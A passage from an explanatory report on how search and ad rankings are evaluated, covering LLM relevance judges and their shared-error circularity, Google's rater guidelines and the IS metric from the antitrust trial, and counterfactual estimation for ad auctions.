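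Saha and colleagues then gave the models relevant articles, with six worked examples in the prompt, and asked them to extract the useful text. At best, the assessors had also highlighted 62% of the text that GPT-4.1-mini extracted, averaged over the queries. This figure is hard to interpret without a comparable one for two people, who would not highlight exactly the same sentences either. In the 2009 collection, Llama extracted more than half of the article in about 81% of cases, which does little to show why the article is relevant. Both models did worse when the useful text was a small part of a long article or scattered over several places.

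Saha and colleagues found only a weak link between Llama's false alarms and how well an article's words matched the query (a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.28). This need not contradict the goldfish experiment, because the articles had all ranked highly in earlier searches, so most of them probably contained the query's words. Even a model that was very sensitive to those words could show a weak correlation in such a sample.

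Relevance grades can be made easier to check by splitting them into separate criteria. In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, Farzi and Dietz (2025) have a model grade each passage separately for exactness, topicality, coverage and contextual fit, and then combine the four grades into one. If the final grade looks wrong, a person can see which of the four grades caused it.

### One model, many personas

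Using one model for all the grading also means that one interpretation of each query decides every score. With human assessors, the worried sibling and the medical reader both have some influence on the scores, at least across a whole collection. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2026) lists this loss of varied opinions among the known risks of machine judges.

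One study tested how much a model's relevance grades change when the prompt tells it to act as a particular person. The five roles were someone close to the query's subject, a domain expert, someone with an unrelated background, a checker of evidence and a professional search rater. For the query "should teachers notify parents about state testing?", the person with an unrelated background was a designer of fashionable nightclubs. Six models graded summaries of documents from two TREC collections, both in these roles and with the standard UMBRELA prompt.

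Compared with the standard prompt, a prompt with a persona moved search systems by an average of 1.4 to 2.7 places in the ranking, depending on the persona and the collection. The largest move was 32 places among 59 systems. Small models caused most of the instability. On the 2020 collection, the average move was 5.2 places with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.8 with the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

The larger models' stability may mean that the order of the systems is robust to differences of opinion, as Voorhees found with people, or that the personas barely change the model's judgements. The personas did not reliably reproduce human views. With GPT-4o, every persona moved the grades further from the human ones on average, in both collections. Personas are useful for finding search systems whose scores depend heavily on the judge, but they are a poor replacement for a varied group of assessors.

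### Judges that share the ranker's errors

Better models will probably reduce many of these errors, and most of the evidence so far comes from small or older models. Clarke and Dietz raise another objection that applies however good the model is. Many search engines now use a language model as a *re-ranker*, which scores the top results for relevance and sorts them again. A language model that judges relevance does the same task, so anyone who knows how the judge works can use it as a re-ranker and submit results in the order it scores them.

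At TREC 2024, a team that included Clarke pooled the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had it compare the best ones in pairs. The resulting run ranked fifth under UMBRELA's automated grades and 28th under the human grades.

Clarke and Dietz simulated everyone doing this by re-ranking all the submitted runs with UMBRELA's grades. The runs consistently improved under human judgements, so UMBRELA is a good re-ranker, but its grades became much less reliable for comparing systems. Its τ with the human ranking fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and to −0.40 among the top five, where it put seven of the ten pairs in the wrong order. Twelve systems had nDCG scores above 0.95 under UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 under the human grades. This is another example of Goodhart's law, and developers could cause it without trying to game the evaluation,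 simply by choosing the best re-ranker available.

*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2025) argues that using a model to write the judgements puts a ceiling on measured performance. A system that copies the model's judgements gets a perfect score, so a better system loses points when it finds a relevant page that the model failed to recognise as relevant.

The dispute is about whether a judge can detect errors that it shares with the ranker. Suppose a ranker puts a page first because the page repeats the query, though it doesn't answer it. A judge with the same weakness gives the page a 3, which raises the ranker's score. Testing more queries will not help, because averaging only removes errors that are unrelated to the ranker, not those that favour it. Human assessors make many mistakes too, but there is usually no reason for their mistakes to match those of a particular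 ranker.

Supporters of machine judges can reply that a judge need not make the same errors as the ranker. A live search engine has to answer in a fraction of a second, while a judge can use a far larger model and spend much longer on each page, so it should catch many of the mistakes caused by the ranker's need for speed. This is plausible, but the advantage shrinks as search engines adopt stronger re-rankers, and it doesn't help with mistakes that both models learned from similar training data.

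There is direct evidence that judges favour rankings from related models. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) used re-rankers as judges and found that they did better than UMBRELA in about 40% to 50% of cases. They also rated their own rankings highest, followed by those of re-rankers from the same family. Judges that don't reason step by step preferred other re-rankers that don't, even ones from different families, to one that does.

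*Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (Fernandes and Pereira, 2026) provides less direct evidence. The study used Jev, a model that outputs decisions and probabilities instead of text, to re-rank keyword search results. Re-ranking raised nDCG@10 by 90% on a collection graded by a language model and by 13% on one graded by human experts. Errors shared by Jev and the grading model may explain part of the difference, but the model-graded collection also consisted of short web passages rather than long legal documents, and Jev had ten times as many candidates to choose from there.

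Choosing a judge from a different model family should help. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a method for evaluating written reports, held up in a test for circularity when it combined a judge from a different family with a requirement to ground the evaluation in the source documents. But *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* found bias across families, which suggests that models from different developers may still share errors. To measure how many errors a judge and a ranker share, evaluators still need people to grade a sample of the same pages, especially those that both models rank near the top.

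## How Google measures search quality

Google pays people to grade search results and publishes the instructions they follow, called the *General Guidelines* (2025). The January 2025 edition grew from 170 pages to 181, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* (2025), and the September edition has 182. In February 2026, Grounding Page's fact sheet *Google Search Quality Rater Guidelines* still listed the September edition as the latest.

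The guidelines are an informal specification. They describe a good result in ordinary language, and a person has to decide whether a result fits. In May 2026 John Mueller of Google said that they are "not a guide for search ranking". Search Engine Roundtable (2026), a trade site for people who try to improve their sites' rankings, responded that they are still a guide to the pages Google wants to rank. Both statements can be true, because the guidelines describe the results Google wants, not the program that produces them.

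### Page Quality and Needs Met

Raters use two main scales. *Page Quality* measures how well a page achieves its purpose, whatever query led to it. The rater first works out why the page exists. If the page is harmful, deceptive, untrustworthy or spam, the rater grades it Lowest. Otherwise the rater considers the effort, originality and skill that went into the page, its accuracy and the site's reputation among independent sources, then picks a grade from Lowest to Highest, including half steps. No type of page is inherently rated higher than another, so a joke page can score as highly as an encyclopedia entry. Standards are stricter for subjects where bad information can do serious harm, such as the symptoms of dehydration.

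*Needs Met* measures how helpful a result is for a particular query. It has five main grades, and the examples here are Google's own.

| Grade | Meaning | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully Meets | The one result nearly everyone wants | amazon | The Amazon website |
| Highly Meets | Very helpful for a reasonable reading of the query | 1969 moon landing | NASA's page on Apollo 11 |
| Moderately Meets | Helpful, but less satisfying | emperor penguin | A 14-second video of a baby penguin |
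| Slightly Meets | Less helpful, or helpful only for an unlikely reading | hot dog | A page about an obscure 1984 film |
| Fails to Meet | Useless to almost everyone | tooth loss five years old | A page about tooth loss in pike |

A page can score high on one scale and low on the other. For the query "how many octaves on a guitar", a result that shows the number for a piano fails to meet the user's needs, even though it links to a good page about pianos.

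Under the guidelines, raters assess ambiguous queries by estimating how many people have each meaning in mind. For "mercury", the planet and the chemical element are both common meanings, while a British aircraft from the Second World War is an unlikely one. An astronomy page and a chemistry page can therefore both earn Highly Meets. This method avoids a separate rule for every query, but it doesn't determine which of the two pages should come first. Google asks for a varied set of very helpful results without providing a formula for ordering them.

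Google acknowledges that most queries have no single right answer. It applies the label *Know Simple* only to queries that can be answered in a sentence or two and whose answer most people would agree on. A query about Barack Obama's height qualifies, but the query "barack obama" doesn't, because one person may want a biography and another his latest posts.

Some of the rules for raters are policy choices that data about users could not settle. Raters must represent the people in their region and set aside their own opinions. But when a query could be about either anatomy or pornography, they must assume it is about anatomy, even if many users want pornography.

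### A borderline case

Raters have to use judgement even with 182 pages of instructions. Suppose someone searches for the speed of Novak Djokovic's fastest serve and gets a page that gives it only as "over 200 km/h". Google grades this Slightly Meets. Someone else asks how long the film *Oppenheimer* is and gets a page that quotes one of its actors: "I think it's almost three hours." Google grades this Fails to Meet, because the actor sounds too unsure for the reader to have any confidence in the answer.

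Both pages give a rough figure, but the user wanted an exact one. Under Google's general rule, a result without the specific fact the user wants can't be rated Slightly Meets, which seems to rule out that rating for the Djokovic page too. The different grades are defensible because one page states its figure as fact and the other reports a guess. But a rater who knew only the rule could easily have given both pages the same grade.

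For the query "1600 pennsylvania ave washington dc", Google gives a map of the White House a range of grades, because some users would be fully satisfied with the map and others would want photographs or a description.

### From ratings to a score

Google uses raters partly to compare two versions of its search engine. Google's blog explains that in a *side-by-side test*, a rater sees results from the current version next to results from a proposed one and evaluates how helpful the pages in each set are. The test can show which version raters prefer, though both may be poor.

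Google also turns ratings into a score called *information satisfaction*, or IS. Much of the public information about it comes from *United States v. Google*, a case in which the Justice Department and most US states accused Google of illegally maintaining a monopoly in search. The version discussed at trial, IS4@5, covers the top five positions on the results page, counting features such as answer boxes as well as ordinary links.

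*Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023), a set of slides by an expert witness for the plaintiffs, gives the weights of the five positions as 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2. The first position carries 44% of the total weight, compared with 34% in nDCG over five positions. If an answer box and a map fill the top two places, the links below carry only 34% of the weight, so a large improvement in how Google orders them may barely change the score.

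Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president for search, testified that the company calculates IS for samples of queries and examines those with low scores to find out what went wrong. To give a sense of scale, he said that removing Wikipedia from the index would lower IS by about half a point. The drop is limited because other pages contain much of the same information and would move up to replace Wikipedia's.

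Google's staff knew the score had limits. An internal document from 2021 called it "an approximation of user utility" and told readers to treat it that way. According to other documents that Oard presented, raters may not understand technical queries, can't accurately judge how popular something is, and tend to undervalue new pages when a query calls for recent information.

### How Google combines its signals

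Raters can't grade every page, so the search engine ranks pages by *signals*, measurable features of a page, a query or the way users have behaved. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), notes used as an exhibit in the case, describes how Google combines more than 100 raw signals. Google takes their logarithms and adds them with different weights to form a smaller number of top-level signals, then combines these into one score that determines the order of the links. With logarithms, a rise in a raw signal from 10 to 100 has the same effect as a rise from 100 to 1,000, so no single large number dominates.

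Engineers design most of the signals by hand. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) records another call, in which Hyung-Jin Kim explains that engineers choose a curve for each signal and determine its thresholds. For most signals, they fit the curve by regression to data that includes page content, clicks and human ratings. Google prefers this approach because engineers can see what to fix when something breaks. An internal tool lets them compare two results signal by signal and see why one ranked higher, but it doesn't show whether that ranking was correct.

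### Clicks as evidence

Google also uses clicks, which are cheaper and far more plentiful than ratings. A signal called Navboost counts how often people clicked on a page for a given query over the previous 13 months, broken down by location and device type. But Nayak said on the January call that Google avoids simply predicting clicks, because they are easy to manipulate and a poor proxy for user experience.

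Google can use clicks as evidence without making them the goal. According to Oard, Google sets Navboost's parameters by trying to maximise the IS ratings of the rankings it produces. The ratings therefore determine how much weight Navboost gives to the information clicks provide about each page.

**Position bias.** Nayak described an early signal that compared how often Google showed a link with how often people clicked on it. The signal favoured links that were already near the top. For "currency conversion", it would have kept a reasonable first link in place even if that link was no better than the second.

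Suppose that 80% of users look at the first link and 40% look at the second, and that half of those who look at either link click on it. The first link gets clicks from 40% of all users and the second from 20%, so the first seems twice as good. Even if the second page were better, and 70% of those who looked at its link clicked, it would get clicks from only 28% of all users. It would stay in second place, where fewer people see it, and the next month's data would again favour the first link.

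In this example, dividing each link's click rate by the share of users who looked at it removes the bias. The first link scores 50%, and the second, better link scores 70%. However, a search engine records clicks but usually has to estimate which links users looked at. A Google engineer developed a version of the signal that took position into account, though the public copy of the notes leaves out the details.

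Even unbiased clicks would not settle every question. Nayak recalled reports that Google's top link for "did the Holocaust occur" was a page by a Holocaust denier. Google changed its system so that reliable results came first. He contrasted this query with "Michael Jordan", where variety in the results has a different value. Somebody at Google had to decide that a good answer to the Holocaust query does not need a range of views. The working specification seems to grow through embarrassing cases like this one, much as court rulings add detail to a vague statute.

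Website owners also force Google to change how it measures quality. Google once judged a page's quality partly by how many other pages linked to it, so advertisers built large sites full of useless articles. Kim said these "content farms" paid students 50 cents an article. Google then had to develop new signals for quality.

At the time of these calls, Google was opposing proposals that it share data with its rivals. The notes present the stories as examples of innovations that sharing might reveal, which likely explains why they tend to end with Google solving the problem. The stories are better evidence that the problems existed than that the solutions worked.

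Clicks can also correct mistakes that raters would miss. People who search for "nice pictures" normally want attractive images, but on the day of a terrorist attack in Nice, most wanted news and photographs from the city. Raters working from older assumptions could easily give the wrong results a good grade. A 2018 Google document describes a system called Instant Glue that would remove the usual row of images in such a case. It uses clicks and other interactions from the previous 24 hours, with a delay of about ten minutes. Ratings and clicks tend to fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use both.

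### Whether ratings affect rankings

In a note on its guidelines, Google (2023) wrote that ratings "don't directly influence ranking". The trial record appears to contradict this. Oard adapted a table from the slides of Google's own expert, Edward Fox, that lists six ranking components and the data Google used to train them. All six used ratings:

- **Navboost** has parameters that Google tunes to maximise IS ratings.
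- **RankBrain** and **DeepRank**, two machine-learning models, receive their final training on IS ratings.
- **QBST** and **Term Weighting** use ratings to learn how their output should affect the ranking.
- **RankEmbedBERT** learns from documents, queries, click logs and ratings.

Both accounts can be true, because a rating affects the ranking only by changing a general rule. Suppose a rater gives a low grade to a shoe shop's page with thin descriptions. Google may add that grade to many others in a set of training data, but it doesn't look the grade up when someone searches for shoes. If pages with thin descriptions tend to get low grades, a model trained on that data can learn to rank such pages lower, including the shoe shop's page and many that no rater has seen.

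The 2025 guidelines are clearer than the 2023 note about how ratings affect search. They tell raters that no *single* rating can directly move a page, and that ratings supply examples of helpful and unhelpful results for improving search. The word "directly" in the 2023 note was accurate, but a reader could easily conclude from it that ratings are used only for measurement.

Training and evaluating a ranker on the same kind of rating causes the same problem as using a machine judge that shares the ranker's errors. Suppose raters undervalue new pages, as the internal documents warned. A model trained on their ratings learns to put older pages first. When other raters with the same bias grade the new ranking, its IS score rises even though people looking for this morning's news get worse results, as Goodhart's law would predict.

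Training on ratings is still reasonable, because Google writes its rater guidelines to capture what users need, and a model that learns to satisfy careful raters will usually satisfy users too. The harm from training on ratings depends on how far raters' preferences differ from users' preferences. Collecting more ratings of the same kind can't measure that difference, but Google also runs experiments with real users, which can help.

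### The IS score in court

The plaintiffs argued that Google's contracts to be the default search engine on phones and browsers had deprived its rivals of users, and therefore of the data they needed to improve. Fox, on Google's behalf, tested how much this data matters by comparing a fixed copy of Google's search engine with a version in which six components had been retrained on less user data. The two versions differed by 0.113 ± 0.117 IS points, while Google led Microsoft's Bing by 3.924 ± 0.328 points. The user data therefore seemed to account for about 3% of Google's lead, and Fox testified that the rest did not come from user interaction data.

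Oard objected that the experiment understated the value of user data. Google had retrained only six components, chosen for their expected effect on the ordinary links. Fox had never said the six included Glue, which uses clicks, scrolls and other interactions to decide whether and where features such as image rows appear. IS4@5 counts those features, so the experiment may have missed a large part of the effect of user data.

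He also argued that the 3.9-point gap overstated the difference between the two search engines, because Google had trained its ranking components on IS ratings and Bing had not. He called this "teaching to the test". Oard's slides give no estimate of how many of the 3.9 points the training explains. The objection is a good one when IS is used to compare companies, but it is weaker when Google compares two of its own versions, because both have had similar training.

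Another objection was that raters had judged the results only as they would appear on a phone. An internal Google document from August 2020 contained the remark "On Desktop, Google is comparable to Bing". When a lawyer asked about the gap on desktop computers, Fox replied that Google had decided some years earlier to run all its rater experiments on mobile, and "that's all I know". A single remark is not a measurement, and "comparable" could cover a modest difference, but the choice of device probably matters a great deal for this comparison. In 2020 Google handled nearly 90% of US searches and almost 95% of those on mobile devices, so its rivals' users were disproportionately on desktops, where nobody had measured the gap.

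The way Google collected Bing's results also made the comparison less reliable. In one method, Bing received no information about the user's location, which made Google look much better. In another, both engines received the location, but Bing's results included maps and listings while Google's were plain links. Google asked in an internal 2020 document why the two methods produced such different outcomes. The margin of 0.328 does little to address this problem, because a statistical margin normally covers chance variation, not a fault that affects every measurement in the same way. The 3.9-point lead is good evidence that raters preferred Google's mobile results under Google's test conditions, but much weaker evidence of how far ahead Google was for users in general.

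In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (August 2024), Judge Amit Mehta nevertheless called Google "the industry's highest quality search engine" and credited its engineers and business decisions. He still ruled that Google had broken the law, because its exclusive contracts had kept rivals from competing. He also treated user data as more important than Fox's 3% might suggest. He found that Google used the data from its default placements to improve its results, and that the contracts had denied rivals the same opportunity.

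That finding shaped the remedies. In his September 2025 *Memorandum Opinion* for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search index and user-interaction data with qualified competitors. He granted less data than the plaintiffs had requested and excluded advertising data. He wrote that the court had no expertise in the business of search engines and should approach the task with humility. The order may help rivals build better rankings without requiring the court to define what a better ranking is.

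Both sides appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that antitrust enforcers asked the appeals court in July 2026 to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Google wants the finding overturned, arguing that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). If the appeals court accepts that argument, evidence that Google's results are better could matter more than it did at trial. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the court to hear oral arguments as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

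## Estimating what a different ad placement would have done

Search engines choose their ads with a separate system, an auction that runs whenever someone enters a query. Each click on an ad brings in a known payment, so a company can count the results. Engineers planning a change to the system can therefore ask how many clicks the new version would have produced last month. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) showed how to answer such questions from logged data in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, using the ad engine of Microsoft's Bing. Their answers are *counterfactual estimates*, meaning estimates of what would have happened under a different system.

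### How the auction works

Advertisers write their ads in advance, choose keywords and state a bid, the most they will pay for a click. When a query arrives, the engine goes through five steps:

1. It finds the eligible ads, those whose keywords match the query, and looks up their bids.
2. A statistical model predicts the probability of a click for each ad in each position on the page.
3. The engine multiplies the bid by the probability to get a *rank score* for each ad in each position.
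4. It picks the layout with the highest total score, which settles how many ads to show and where. Each ad must reach a minimum score for its position, called the *reserve*, and the layout must follow other rules, such as a ban on showing several ads from one advertiser.
5. It sets the price of a click. Each advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have produced the same layout.

Suppose three shops bid on "running shoes", the page has room for two ads, and the reserve is 4 cents in both positions.

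| Ad | Bid | Click chance, top | Score, top | Click chance, second | Score, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department store | $3.00 | 4% | 12¢ | 2% | 6¢ |
| Marketplace | $1.00 | 10% | 10¢ | 5% | 5¢ |
| Specialist shop | $0.50 | 12% | 6¢ | 6% | 3¢ |

The best layout puts the department store first and the marketplace second, for a total of 17 cents. Swapping them would give 16 cents. The department store pays $2.50 per click, because at that bid its top score would be 10 cents, equal to the marketplace's. The marketplace pays $0.80, because 5% of $0.80 equals the reserve. The specialist shop has the ad that people are most likely to click, but it bids too little to appear.

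### Three parties, three rankings

The search engine runs the auction and designs it to serve its own interests. Users and advertisers may want a different order. Here are some invented figures for the same three ads, each shown 1,000 times in the top position:

| Ad | Total rank score | Users who buy shoes they keep | Extra profit the ad brings its advertiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department store | $120 | 10 | $60 |
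| Marketplace | $100 | 40 | $150 |
| Specialist shop | $60 | 60 | $90 |

The search engine would put the department store first, the specialist shop would serve users best, and the marketplace's ad creates the most profit for advertisers. The department store is losing money, since its 40 clicks cost $100 and bring in $60. It may not know this, because most of the people who click would have bought from it anyway. Princeton University's *Pre-read* (2020), a course note on ads and prediction, explains that an advertiser needs to know how many additional purchases an ad causes, and that click rates are a poor measure of this.

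The search engine can't ignore the other two parties for long. Too many irrelevant ads lead people to ignore ads or switch to a competitor. Bottou and colleagues note that engines have therefore added terms for relevance and user satisfaction to the rank score. Someone still has to decide how to weight these terms.

### Why the logs mislead

A search engine's logs contain millions of pages with the ads shown and the clicks they received, but comparing pages with different layouts can mislead us about which layout works better. Bottou and colleagues give an example. They were considering a new click model that would predict clicks on the second ad partly from the strength of the ad above it. To find out whether a strong top ad helps or hurts the one below, they took 4,000 Bing pages with at least two ads above the search results. On half of these pages, the existing model had given the top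 ad less than a 15% chance of a click. The table shows how often people clicked on the second ad.

| Top ad's predicted click rate | All pages | Second ad predicted weak | Second ad predicted strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| 15% or more | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Over all pages, the second ad did better below a strong top ad. But it did worse below a strong top ad both among pages with a weak second ad and among pages with a strong one. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, happens because 25% of the pages with a strong top ad also had a strong second ad, compared with 9% of the other pages.

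The likely explanation is that some users are ready to buy. They click more on every ad, and the engine predicts more clicks on every ad for the kinds of query they type. The user's intention is a *confounder*, a common cause of what the engine showed and what the user did. Splitting the pages by the strength of the second ad removes some of the influence of intention, but another, unrecorded confounder could reverse the result again.

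Even if a strong top ad does reduce clicks on the ad below it, the new, more accurate click model could lose both clicks and money. It would predict fewer clicks for second ads on commercial pages, so more of these ads would miss the reserve and move to the side of the page, where fewer people notice them.

### Reweighting a randomised log

A controlled experiment avoids confounding by randomly assigning users to the old or new version. But someone has to build the new version first, and each experiment typically takes a couple of months. Bottou and colleagues instead randomise some of the engine's choices once, log the probability of each choice, and use that log to evaluate many possible changes.

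The method is called *importance weighting*. Each logged outcome counts for more if the new policy would have made that choice more often than the old one did, and for less if it would have made it less often:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ × P\*(aᵢ | xᵢ) / P(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of logged queries and yᵢ is the number of clicks on query i. The engine showed layout aᵢ in context xᵢ, which includes the query. P is the probability that the logged system would choose that layout, and P\* is the probability that the new policy would.

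Suppose an engine handled 1,000 queries and decided at random how many ads to show. It showed one ad on 900 queries, which brought 90 clicks, and two ads on 100 queries, which brought 15 clicks. How would it have done by showing each layout half the time? The one-ad clicks get a weight of 0.5/0.9 and the two-ad clicks a weight of 0.5/0.1, so the estimate is

(90 × 0.5/0.9 + 15 × 0.5/0.1) / 1,000 = (50 + 75) / 1,000 = 0.125 clicks per query.

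The logged system got 0.105 clicks per query. The estimate of 0.125 is easy to check because it is halfway between the 0.10 clicks per query from one ad and the 0.15 from two. The formula is more useful when the probabilities vary by query and there are too many possible layouts to compare by hand.

The estimate depends on random assignment. Suppose the engine had instead shown two ads only to the 100 people who seemed readiest to buy, and that these people would have clicked just as often if shown one ad. The log would look the same, and using the overall shares of 0.9 and 0.1 as probabilities would again give 0.125. But the true figure would be 0.105, because the second ad would have added no clicks.

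Bottou and colleagues tested the method on Bing by multiplying the reserves for ads above the results by a random number, usually between about 0.5 and 1.7. They logged 22 million pages over five weeks and used them to estimate the effect of raising or lowering the reserves. On a separate share of traffic, they also ran the engine with reserves about 18% lower, and the measured results closely matched the estimates. The randomisation slightly increased the number of ads above the results but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

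They then made the estimates more precise by basing the weight on the probability of the page instead of the exact reserve. This works because users see the ads but not the reserves, and many different reserves produce the same page. The same data then gave accurate estimates over a wider range of reserves.

### Choices the log rarely contains

The weights become large when the logged system rarely made a choice that the new policy would make often. Suppose the engine showed two ads on only 10 of the 1,000 queries. Each click on those pages now has a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50. If the 10 pages brought one click, the estimate for the half-and-half policy would be about 0.10. With two clicks, it would be about 0.15. One extra click would therefore make the new policy look much better than the current one instead of no better. If the engine never showed two ads, the log would contain no information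 about them and the formula would divide by zero.

Bottou and colleagues deal with this by discarding outcomes whose weights exceed a limit and calculating how much the discarded outcomes could change the estimate. In the example, suppose the limit excludes the two-ad pages. The one-ad pages, which make up half of the pages under the new policy, would contribute 0.05 clicks per query. The contribution of the other half is unknown, so if no query can bring more than one click, the total lies between 0.05 and 0.55. Logging another million queries in the same proportions would not narrow this range unless the engineers also raised the limit. If they kept the limit, they would need to show two ads more often to narrow the range.

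Random choices can cost money, so companies limit them. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System*, trained a model to adjust the weights in Pinterest's ad ranking formula. They used random weights on at most 0.5% of requests. They first chose random weights close to those already in use, but this gave the model too few examples of other weights to learn from. Choosing evenly among 1,000 combinations worked better.

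### Users and advertisers react

Bottou and colleagues asked how the system would have performed with different reserves "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". To match this condition, they randomised individual pages on Bing rather than users. Nobody saw one version long enough to form new habits, so the estimates leave out any effect such habits would have.

Users' habits matter a great deal. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), of Google, measured how people learn to ignore ads or pay more attention to them. They showed one group of users the new version for several months while another saw the old one, then showed both groups the same version. If the groups still clicked at different rates, the earlier experience must have changed their behaviour. To get results sooner, the researchers also showed the new version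 to a fresh random group for one day at a time and compared that group's clicks with those of the long-term group, which was already used to the new version.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the main cause of these changes was the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked before, including the pages the ads led to. Google had changed its auction in 2011 to give more weight to satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the paper reports was good for both users and the business. A short experiment would probably have suggested the opposite, because removing ads immediately reduces clicks.

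Even a month-long experiment can be too short to measure the full effect of ads. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) describes a 21-month experiment on the music service Pandora in which more ads led people to listen less. The effect was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have indicated. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, withholds particular types of ad from some users and compares them with everyone else. According to *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework and Its Applications* (2025), it uses the results to make weekly estimates of how much ads reduce engagement for each of hundreds of millions of users, and can use these estimates when choosing ads.

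Experiments on users don't capture how advertisers respond, because the same advertisers bid for both groups. Suppose a new layout is estimated to raise revenue by 10%, but the extra clicks come from people who rarely buy. If advertisers respond by cutting their bids by 15% and prices fall in proportion, revenue ends up 6.5% lower than under the old layout.

Bottou and colleagues propose a way to predict how advertisers will respond to small changes. They assume that advertisers have already found the bids that suit them best. If a slightly higher bid would bring an advertiser ten more clicks for an extra $20, a click must be worth about $2 to that advertiser. The search engine's operator can use this value to work out how the best bid would shift after a change to the auction. The operator isn't allowed to alter bids at random to collect the data, but it can alter its own click predictions,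 which affect the layout in the same way. The method gives little information about advertisers who rarely win and none about those who have yet to place a bid.

Advertisers may also not react to a change because they don't notice it. According to slides from the Justice Department (2024), Google witnesses agreed at the antitrust trial that the company adjusts the weights in its ad auction and that these "tunings" can affect prices. The court found that Google raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for the auction's ordinary fluctuations, as PPC Land's *google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling* reports. An estimate that assumes advertisers don't react would be fairly accurate for such a change, but only because they couldn't detect it.

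### Choosing what to count

Importance weighting can estimate what any outcome in the log would have been under a different ad placement. The y in the formula can stand for clicks, revenue or purchases, but the method can't determine which of them to use or which placement is right. It also averages over everyone, so a policy can score well while showing a job ad mostly to men.

An experiment on an Android app store shows how much depends on that choice. In *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026) assigned more than five million users to see between one and six ads per search for 66 days. Each user stayed in the same group throughout, so the results include some changes in habits. Compared with one ad, six ads raised revenue per user by 43%, but users installed 5% fewer apps and the share who searched on a given day fell by 2.2%. Searches per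 user rose by 3.3%, probably because people had more trouble finding what they wanted, so a company that measured success by searches would have counted the increase as an improvement.

Showing six ads instead of one brought in 15.5 more units of revenue per user, in the study's disguised currency, but led to 0.165 fewer installs per user. Six ads are therefore better than one only if an install is worth less than about 94 units. The experiment measured both effects precisely, but it did not measure the value of an install. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan leave that to the company, which might base it on how much a satisfied user is likely to spend later.

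Once the company has set this value, software that varies the number of ads can do better than any fixed number. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan built a system that uses recent revenue and installs to choose the number for each query. Extra ads brought in no more money on queries where ads rarely led to installs, so the system shows fewer there. In a 22-day test on 22.3 million users, it earned about as much as always showing five ads, with about 3% more installs. A tenth of users stayed in groups that each saw a fixed number of ads, so the log still included numbers the system rarely chose.

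Pinterest's results also depended on the goal. When Yang and colleagues trained their model to maximise revenue alone, revenue rose by 0.23% compared with manual tuning, but the click rate fell by 0.74% and the rate of purchases and other conversions fell by 6.29%. When they added a reward for clicks, with the same weight for every type of campaign, the click rate rose by 11.0% and revenue fell by 1.29%. A version with separate weights for each type of campaign raised clicks by 9.71% and conversions by 1.26%, with no significant change in revenue. Most companies would probably prefer the last version, but the researchers still chose its weights. *NGA* (2025) describes an auction run by a generative model, which likewise balances revenue against user experience using a constant that its designers set to 5.

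The ads a generative model predicts people will respond to can also differ from the ads a platform most wants to show. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou gives each ad a short code and has a model write the codes of suitable ads piece by piece. The model learns from logged behaviour, so it favours ads that resemble those people responded to before. *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xiao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten ads the model rated most likely with the ten that had the highest expected revenue. On average, the lists shared only 2.1% of their ads. After the researchers used expected revenue both to train the model and to guide how it wrote the codes, the overlap rose to 29.8%. The full system, which included other improvements, raised revenue by 3.07% over the previous one. The "value" in the paper's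 title is commercial value, and revenue is the only outcome it reports from live tests.

Measuring users' interests directly does not settle the matter either, because different measures disagree. Facebook has kept a small random group of users almost free of ads since 2013. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, most of whom worked for Facebook's owner Meta, found that people who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on the site than this group. Yet the median price people wanted for giving up Facebook for a month was $31.04 for those with ads and $31.95 for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ads therefore look harmful when judged by time spent, but nearly harmless when judged by price. Price is probably closer to what users care about, since people may spend less time on Facebook because an ad has taken them to another site. But the study compared the usual number of ads with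 almost none, so it does not estimate the effect of showing half as many.

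## A legal limit on skewed ad delivery at Meta

An ad system can earn more money and please its users on average while showing a job ad mostly to men. In the United States this may break civil rights law, even if the advertiser wanted to reach everyone. In 2022 Meta settled a federal case about housing ads on Facebook. The settlement led to a numerical limit on how much the people who see a housing ad can differ from the people eligible to see it. Meta still decides almost everything else about who sees which ad.

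### Skewed audiences for neutral ads

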